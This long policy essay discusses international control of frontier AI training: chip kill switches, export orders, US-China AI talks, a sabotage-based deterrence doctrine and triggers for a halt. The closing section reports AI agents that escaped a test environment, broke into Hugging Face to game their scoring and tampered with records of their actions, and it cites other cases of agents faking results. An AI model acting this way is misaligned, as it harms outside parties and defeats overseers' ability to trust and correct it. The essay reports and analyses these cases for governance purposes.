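The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. It also told the department to study further measures, including ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the department judged such measures appropriate, it would have had to require them, without another vote in Congress. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that modifying functionality could mean reducing performance or adding a kill switch. The Chinese regulator therefore had a real basis for its worry about future chips, though not for its claim about the H20.

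Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered a softer version in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) drops the study of modified functionality and gives the department a year to write its rules. Companies could comply through audits at the customer's site, regular declarations by a trustworthy American operator, or timed messages like those described above. The department could waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

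| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location checks on exported chips | A reliable way to detect illegal diversion |
| Time allowed | 180 days | One year |
| Physical changes to chips for location checks | Not excluded | No duty to require them |
| Shutdown or reduced function | The department must study it for illegally acquired chips | No duty to require it |
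| Chips inside the United States | Outside the main requirement | Expressly exempt |

Supporters overstate the protection in the fourth row. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text only prevents the section from being read as an instruction to require one, and it leaves the department's other legal powers intact. Lawyers could dispute whether those powers would let it require a kill switch, but a foreign government would be unwise to treat the clause as a ban.

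The last row matters more for a shared halt. The bill would have foreign buyers tell Washington where their chips are, but American data centres would report nothing. China therefore could not use it to check American compliance with a treaty or as a model of equal treatment.

Nvidia's position on chip tracking has shifted considerably. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia already had a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove where their chips are and now covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026 it made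 the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). The US Commerce Department uses the tool's records in audits.

In August 2025 Nvidia contrasted hardware controls with optional software that the user controls. For these customers, the Fleet Intelligence software is no longer optional. Although it is not a kill switch, a buyer could reasonably wonder whether Nvidia would still object to kill switches under similar pressure from Congress.

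The bill is now close to passing. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July senators moved to attach it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December, which Faisal describes as the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them. Both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill, and the president has to sign it.

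The two companion measures would give Washington more direct leverage than location checks. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would require foreign firms such as ASML to get American permission before servicing certain chipmaking machines in China. Because these machines eventually stop working without maintenance, control over servicing would give Washington a slow way to switch them off.

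### Europe's F-35s

America's allies have had similar doubts about the F-35, a fighter jet that many European air forces fly. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it, and a rumour spread that Washington could disable its allies' F-35s remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the aircraft has a kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that one existed, and the Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland could fly its jets without asking anyone's permission.

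No public evidence of a remote switch has appeared. But customers can't easily confirm the denials, because the United States told its partners in 2009 that none of them would receive the software's source code. Flying the jets also doesn't show an air force whether a command that has never been sent could disable them.

The jets' dependence on American support is much better established. Most customers draw spare parts from a shared pool that the Pentagon manages. The jets also need regularly updated data files to recognise enemy radars, and American personnel in Florida prepare or support most of these updates. If Washington withheld both, the jets would still take off at first, but fewer would be fit to fly each month and they would be easier to shoot down. Israel is a partial exception because it has negotiated more freedom to use its own systems.

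Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He didn't know whether a kill switch existed, but pointed out that the Americans could disable the aircraft by stopping the supply of parts. Seven months later Denmark ordered 16 more. Spain, which had the Eurofighter as a European alternative, ruled out the F-35 in August 2025. Neither decision was based on the kill switch alone, but both fit the pattern of China's chip purchases. A buyer who fears dependence may still accept it if the product is much better than the alternative or switching suppliers would cost too much.

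A chip licence would make a buyer's dependence more explicit than the F-35's reliance on parts and data does, because the buyer would know exactly which permission it needed and how long it would last. Withholding a licence would also take effect much faster than withholding parts and data, which makes licences a better tool for halting training but more frightening for the buyer.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

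In June 2026 the United States showed that it could cut off foreign users of AI without doing anything to their chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and doesn't require the department to publish a general rule first. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable and Mythos models, with no exception for allies.

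The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, including Americans, because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The government cited national security but had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* examined it, so customers could not read its terms.

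The department then allowed release to some trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The order made Anthropic withdraw a service but did not halt its training of new models. It still took effect quickly. One official signed a letter, and within about a day the company had switched off the service around the world, without a council vote or any need to wait for a licence to expire.

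A ministry or bank abroad that relied on Fable 5 had no say in the decision and no technical way around it, because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A customer running a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected. The best downloadable models are Chinese, so an American order meant to protect American technology gave other countries a reason to try Chinese models.

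A key to the chips under a shared halt system would not have prevented any of this. If Britain had held one of five keys to the data centres running Fable 5, it could have helped to stop the chips, but it could not have forced Anthropic to keep serving British users. A country that joined a licensing system mainly to secure its access to American AI would need a separate promise of supply, and the United States would have to be willing to keep that promise in a crisis.

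### Three different fears

People who object to kill switches often have different things in mind, and a safeguard that deals with one may do nothing for another.

| What the buyer fears | Effect of an inspectable design | Effect of shared keys |
|---|---|---|
| A secret switch | Makes one harder to hide | None, because a hidden switch bypasses the official keys |
| A known switch held by one foreign state | Confirms that the switch works as described | Helps if no single state can stop the chips |
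| A known switch held by several states | Shows that the agreed rules are the ones in the chip | Already in place; the fear is of how the others will vote |

Nvidia denied the accusation that its H20 chip contained a secret switch. The open designs and factory inspections that Aarne and Petrie propose would be a better answer, because Chinese engineers could check for themselves. But failing to find a switch would not prove that there was none, so a government that wanted an excuse to favour its own manufacturers could always ask for another test.

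Shared keys could make this fear worse, because a lock adds circuits that can stop the chip, and those circuits would be the most valuable place to hide an override. A government that is nervous about ordinary chips will be more nervous about chips with an official off switch, no matter how many signatures the switch requires.

When one foreign state openly holds the switch, inspection can't reassure the buyer, who already knows that the switch works. Reassurance has to come from the decision rule, and unanimity is the wrong rule for this purpose. If the United States alone holds the key, one foreign government can deny a Chinese data centre its licence. If five governments including China must all sign the licence, any of four foreign governments can block it. China gains a veto over everyone else's chips, which may be worth having, but its own chips are more exposed than they were under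 sole American control. Requiring only four of the five signatures would at least force a hostile government to find a partner before it could block a licence.

Under joint control, the remaining political fear is that the other keyholders might act together to halt a buyer's training for commercial reasons, or because they honestly misjudge the danger. No design can remove this fear, because any switch that can halt the buyer's training can also be misused against the buyer. Requiring keyholders to halt their own clusters too would at least make abuse expensive for them.

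That protection is particularly important for countries without a key, of which there would be nearly 190 if five governments held keys. For Brazil or Switzerland, a jointly held switch would still be under foreign control, and only somewhat less likely to be used on a whim than a switch held by one government. Such countries might accept it as a condition of buying good chips, especially if permanent rights kept ordinary services running during a halt. They might also distrust a treaty written mostly by its keyholders.

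### When buyers would still choose domestic chips

Whether a buyer leaves depends on the price of the alternative as well as how much the buyer fears a shutdown. Suppose a company can do the same work with $1 billion of licensed foreign chips or $1.5 billion of domestic ones that nobody abroad can switch off, and a shutdown would cost it $5 billion in lost business. The domestic chips are worth the extra $500 million only if the chance of a shutdown over the chips' lifetime is above 10%, because 10% of $5 billion is $500 million. If shared keys reduced that chance from 15% to 5%, the company would buy the foreign chips.

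Suppose instead that the buyer is a defence ministry, and that losing its computing during a war would cost it the equivalent of $50 billion. It would break even at a 1% chance of a shutdown, so it would still buy domestic chips if the chance were 5%. These illustrative numbers suggest that shared keys could be enough to keep many commercial customers but not to persuade armed forces. Governments can also overrule companies, as China did in 2025 when it discouraged purchases that its technology firms wanted to make.

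The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would help American sales, because without them Washington must either restrict exports broadly, which sends customers to Chinese suppliers, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. The argument is plausible for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which want more American chips than Washington has been comfortable selling them. It is much less convincing for China, which would remain under the sales ban even if its chips reported their location accurately.

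What works for location checks may not work for an off switch. A customer that agrees to report where its chips are gives up some privacy but keeps its computing power. If it agrees to chips that need a licence to run, it could lose the computing power too, and would probably want lower prices or guaranteed supply in return.

Fear of a foreign off switch is only one of China's reasons to make its own chips, and perhaps not the main one. Even chips with a perfectly trustworthy lock could be withheld under the AI Overwatch Act or the next change in export policy. Making its own chips would not fully free China from foreign control either, as long as its factories depend on foreign machines that need servicing. Each new restriction gives China more reason to make those machines too, and doing so would in time weaken the concentrated supply chain that most proposals for a halt rely on.

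A government that secretly planned to break a halt would have the strongest reason to avoid licensed chips, and a better lock would give it even more reason. Shared keys might reassure an honest buyer, but not this government, because they could be used to enforce the halt against it. A treaty would therefore have to require the same lock on chips that countries make themselves, and its inspectors would need access to the chip factories.

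## Whether the United States and China would accept a foreign veto

A foreign veto over frontier training would cover the AI projects a government cares about most, including those on its own territory and its own chips. A government that buys foreign chips, by contrast, can still decide which of its projects depend on them. Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other such a veto. In 2026, though, they resumed formal talks on AI risks after a two-year break, and people inside the leading American AI companies began asking for a slower pace.

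### What the AI companies asked for

In its June report, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, which went further than anything its chief executive published later in the year. Because the offer came from a company, it gave no government a say, and the report left open who would judge whether the rivals had stopped. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement in July, asked only that the US government help prepare the tools.

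In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that had attacked outside systems could have done catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in the same way.
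2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. This step is useful for any later treaty because evaluators inside a company could notice a secret training run that satellites would miss. But they can only report what they find, and they don't work for a foreign government. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

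Two months later, Amodei (2026) was blunter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His proposals for American law include audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

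This is technically compatible with the June report, which called for a pause mechanism, not an immediate pause. But a government deciding whether to negotiate such a mechanism would probably notice that Anthropic's chief executive now thinks pausing is infeasible.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had last held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Those talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

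President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while competing. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Rivals can share that aim fairly easily, because keeping a model from terrorists doesn't require either country to let the other interfere with its laboratories.

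Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations. Combining the two was convenient because the negotiators were already meeting, but it also made trading a concession on safety for one on tariffs easier.

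Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and promises another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text refers to AI and promises an exchange "in" November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term. A treaty would require the two governments to agree on much harder definitions.

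The incident channel is the most concrete result of the year's diplomacy. Bessent says each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

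Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escape and start attacking foreign networks, and Beijing sends an alert. American officials could protect their networks sooner and would be less likely to mistake the attack for an act of war. They would still have no right to see the company's records or to stop it from training the next model. Beijing might also decide not to send the alert, since doing so would mean admitting a failure and perhaps revealing what Chinese models can do.

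It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. In October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred a question about the date to another department, Wallstreetcn reported. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, but there is no clear public evidence that officials held a separate session.

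The meeting's main result on AI comes from Bessent, who said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement but does not list the guardrails.

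Even a detailed version of the military promise would not restrict AI training, because an army could put a human in charge of every strike and still train the most powerful model it could afford.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

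Independent checks could become the basis for verification if they covered training as well as finished models. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either the United States or China could block a declaration, or sign it and then ignore it.

| Step in 2026 | What a foreign government would get | What is missing for a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June report | A company's conditional offer to pause | A role for governments in stopping a run |
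| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Perhaps a share in technical research | Any commitment to use the tools |
| Amodei's two essays | Better evidence, if evaluators shared it | Power to act on the evidence |
| Beijing summit, May | Talks | Any limit on either side |
| Incident channel, September | A warning, if the other side sends one | A right to investigate and stop the developer |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | A promise about military use | Limits on training and a way to check them |
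| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Shared principles and possibly outside checks | Binding rules and a means of stopping |

Most of these steps would give a foreign government information or a promise, but none would let it stop a training run, even temporarily.

### What the two governments say they want

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose anything "to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he also opposed "robust regulation", while Anadolu Agency reports the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would almost by definition include a foreign veto.

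Bessent accepts shared risks more readily, but he also calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The dialogue he described in November includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The administration may be more flexible in private than in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described talks going on in September while Trump was publicly rejecting the idea. Still, discussing guardrails falls far short of giving Beijing the power to halt American AI training.

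China's public position is more favourable to international rules. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. After the United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and warned against closed, exclusive groups, according to Yicai (2026).

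None of this commits China to accepting foreign inspectors or a limit on training. China's preferred forum would also make a veto harder to design, because it would include many governments besides the United States and China, the two that matter most to frontier training.

Chinese scholars have been more specific. Their views are not official policy, but they contribute to the domestic debate. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several of them from around the time of the May summit:

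- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is unrealistic. She prefers narrow measures such as joint exercises and exchanges on testing, and worries that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.
- Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons by agreeing on red lines and on detailed procedures for assessing risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.
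- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing incident reports and testing methods, but says that China would not accept reviews or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also wants developing countries to have a place in AI governance.
- An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an established foreign policy think tank, warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards a workable system.

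Cai objects to rules that Washington writes alone. That leaves room for rules that the two countries write together, and a lock that Chinese engineers helped design might meet the objection. But Xiao and Sun mostly suggest talking, testing and avoiding accidents. None of the four proposes letting either government stop the other's training.

Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defence, argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the United States and China should start working together to contain the dangers of AI. They drew on the history of nuclear arms control but warned against copying it, partly because private companies lead the development of AI. Their argument is a good reason for American and Chinese leaders to talk, but it doesn't settle whether either country should have a veto.

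### The case for refusing

The United States has the most to lose from a halt in the short term, because it has the leading companies and most of the largest data centres. Bessent thinks Chinese-made chips are probably many years behind. An official who believes that will see little reason to give Beijing a veto in return for one over weaker Chinese projects. The official may also doubt that the American lead would last under any agreement, since Chinese researchers could catch up on algorithms while large training runs were halted, unless the agreement restricted research too.

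Chinese officials could see the same agreement as a trap. A halt that started tomorrow would leave American companies with the best existing models and many more chips to run them on. Amodei says that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep export controls in the meantime. Even if his concern about safety is sincere, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that China would be agreeing to stay second. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

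But a halt could sometimes help the country that is behind. If China expects the gap to widen because AI is speeding up American research, it would be better off if both countries stopped now than if both continued. If it expects to catch up soon, it should refuse. The United States has the opposite incentive in each case, so the two governments are unlikely to want a halt at the same time unless both are frightened.

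Military uses make it easier for either government to justify refusing a foreign veto. A model that finds weaknesses in computer systems can help defend or attack them, and each government tends to regard its own work as defence. A foreign veto over training would look to them like a veto over their future weapons. A treaty could exempt military projects, but a company's halted training run might then continue in a military data centre.

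Domestic politics are also an obstacle. A formal treaty needs two thirds of the US Senate, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That may reassure Xi until Trump's term ends in January 2029. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already expect the new chip restrictions and political changes in Washington to test the improved relations.

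Unlike a US president, Xi doesn't need the Senate to approve a treaty. But he has called AI and the digital economy engines of growth, and he would have to explain why an American official could halt frontier AI training in China.

### The case for accepting

The best reason for the United States and China to accept a veto is fear of losing control of AI, which would be worse for both than falling behind. After the OpenAI incident, Amodei thought that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The Chinese government would have as much reason as the American one to want such a swarm stopped, wherever it came from. But each government would have to believe that its rival's next model is dangerous, that its own might be too, and that a halt would help, rather than just fear AI in general.

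A foreign veto would be easier to defend if each country held one over the other. An American president who asked Congress to accept Chinese keys on American data centres could point to the American keys on Chinese ones. This argument works best if both countries expect to have programmes worth stopping, because the leading country would not be swayed by a rival's promise to halt a programme that is far behind.

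Countries have also accepted inspections that once seemed impossible. The 1987 INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For thirteen years, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Soviet Union had resisted intrusive inspections for decades before accepting these, so official refusals in 2026 may not be permanent.

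The inspectors at Votkinsk could check what left the factory, but they could not shut it down. China has never accepted a similar arrangement with the United States, though it does receive international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Votkinsk precedent therefore supports foreign inspectors in data centres much better than it supports giving foreign governments keys that could halt training.

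A right to withdraw would limit how much damage a hostile veto could do. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, as Finke estimates, and either country can leave the agreement with three months' notice, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China refuses to license any American training and secretly continues its own. If the United States gives notice the same day, it can restart after three months. Assuming China advances at the normal American pace, it will have closed three months of the gap by then, and the United States will still be about four months ahead.

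With the twelve months' notice in MIRI's draft, the same betrayal would leave the United States five months behind. A shorter notice period would therefore make a veto much easier to accept, though it would also let a country leave a halt sooner. If the world needed several years to make AI safe, a treaty that either power could leave in three months might only postpone the problem. Withdrawal would also have to end the chips' dependence on foreign licences.

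### Restraint by threatened sabotage

A rival idea does not require consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

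They describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A government would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly sabotage the work, for instance by bribing an insider to damage the training data or by hacking the system so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. A state that expected this response would have less reason to attempt a breakthrough.

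Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the major powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make the situation safer by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and using inspections to show which projects are harmless. In effect, each major power would have a veto over the others' most ambitious training runs without a treaty, shared keys or a vote.

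This reasonably describes what a frightened government might do, and MIRI's draft treaty allows similar attacks as a last resort. But such attacks have serious weaknesses as a way to halt training.

One problem with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that nobody has defined what would trigger a strike. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first, based on a judgment about what a half-trained model might become. If progress comes from a better algorithm instead of a larger data centre, the rival's spies may miss it. They may also mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance.

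Sabotage would also usually do little more than delay training, because researchers would keep their knowledge and the company could restore a saved copy of the model on other machines. Governments could respond by spreading training across many sites, moving it underground or hiding it, which would make any later inspection agreement harder to enforce.

The most dangerous problem is escalation. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, but during a crisis an engineer investigating a failure could easily suspect foreign hackers. Xiao's worry about malfunctions applies here with the roles reversed, since an accidental fault could look like sabotage and lead to retaliation. An open attack on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

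A treaty would let the United States and China ask questions, send inspectors and stop a training run without damaging anything. Supporters of relying on sabotage could reply that a treaty has some of the same problems, because someone still has to decide what to do if a government ignores the vote. This is true, but the threat of sabotage is more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for negotiation, and it might persuade the two governments to prefer a negotiated veto.

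### Signs that a government is moving

A government gives up almost nothing by promising to keep AI under human control, so the promise is weak evidence of whether it would accept a veto. Better evidence would be an action that the government would probably avoid if it intended to refuse.

An early test is whether either government uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies before the press finds out. Doing so would give the other government some reason to trust later reports. Naming the officials who answer the alerts and agreeing on which incidents each government must report would be smaller steps toward that trust.

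Domestic law would be a better sign of whether a country might accept a foreign veto. A government cannot credibly offer a foreign partner the power to stop a training run if its own officials have no clear power to stop one. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June used export controls and did not stop the company from training others. An American law that let regulators halt an unsafe run would make an international promise possible, but it would not prove that the United States was willing to make one, because Congress might pass the law for domestic reasons.

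Applying the same rules at home would be stronger evidence that a government is interested in an agreement. The latest text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States. If Congress removed that exemption and let foreign inspectors see the results, it would accept some of the scrutiny it wants for other countries. China could make a comparable move by registering the chips Huawei makes and admitting inspectors to one large data centre. Either government could start with a civilian site that held few secrets.

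Washington could also offer to relax its chip controls in return for verification, which would suggest that it valued verification more than some of its lead. China could test the offer by saying what access it would allow in exchange. If China turned down a deal that let it catch up, its suspicion of a trap would be easier to judge.

A trial halt would be the most convincing sign that the United States and China would accept a foreign veto. Each government could stop one large training run for a week, let the other's inspectors confirm the halt, and then let the run resume. This would be much less disruptive than a real halt, and both sides would learn whether their officials, companies and equipment could do what a treaty required. A government that refused even a trial would be very unlikely to accept a standing veto.

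Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include rules for the incident channel and a date for the next AI talks.

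## What would trigger a halt and what would end it

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had paused part of their AI training for safety reasons. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. Governments that shared a power to halt training would have to settle both questions in advance, because they would be unlikely to agree during a crisis. The incident behind OpenAI's pause is a useful test of possible triggers.

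### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. Without being told to, AI agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass off improper answers as genuine.

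The activity that led to the attack began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had breached its systems, but OpenAI did not yet know that the agents involved were its own. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the evidence the next day, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. It has since admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

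According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. This was its first safety pause, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It was also worried about Astra, a more capable model that had no part in the attack.

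Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August. Neither company stopped all its research.

### Four kinds of trigger

A compute threshold is the earliest trigger, because it can stop a run before there is a model to test. Governments can agree on how many operations a model's training needs even if they disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The halt can therefore be automatic, with governments voting only on exemptions.

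Developers could get around the threshold more easily than they could dispute the count. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a frontier model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting the finished model compute for longer each time it answers. With the last method, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP might match an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. Existing threshold rules cover only training, so they would not capture this extra computing. Barnett's partial answer is that a model needing that much of it might run only on large clusters that inspectors would already be monitoring.

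The 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft would almost certainly have stopped both OpenAI models before the July incident, as well as every frontier model that has done no known harm.

A capability trigger targets the danger more directly than a compute threshold, but the warning comes later. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the term "tripwire capabilities" for abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and should therefore trigger strong countermeasures. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

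OpenAI's safety policy includes a trigger of this kind. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it, 25 days after the company had acted. A treaty could sensibly use the same standard and require a halt when a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

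But this trigger fired more than three weeks after the attack, and the model that set it off had not taken part. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". A trigger set at High would have fired by February, when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

Capability tests are also easy to dispute. A developer can put little effort into finding dangerous abilities, and a rival can design a test that almost any model would fail. The model may interfere too, as the July agents did when they tampered with records of their own actions. A worrying result could automatically pause a training run for a few weeks while testers from other countries repeated the test. Governments would then vote on any longer halt.

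A serious incident is harder to dismiss than a test score, but a halt triggered by one would come after the damage had begun, and would depend on how "serious" was defined. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident." *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth requires a model to use deception against its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute every part of that fourth category. A California official told legislators that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

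If the threshold for a halt were much lower, halts would be constant. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Governments would soon stop obeying a treaty that halted the world's frontier training after every such case.

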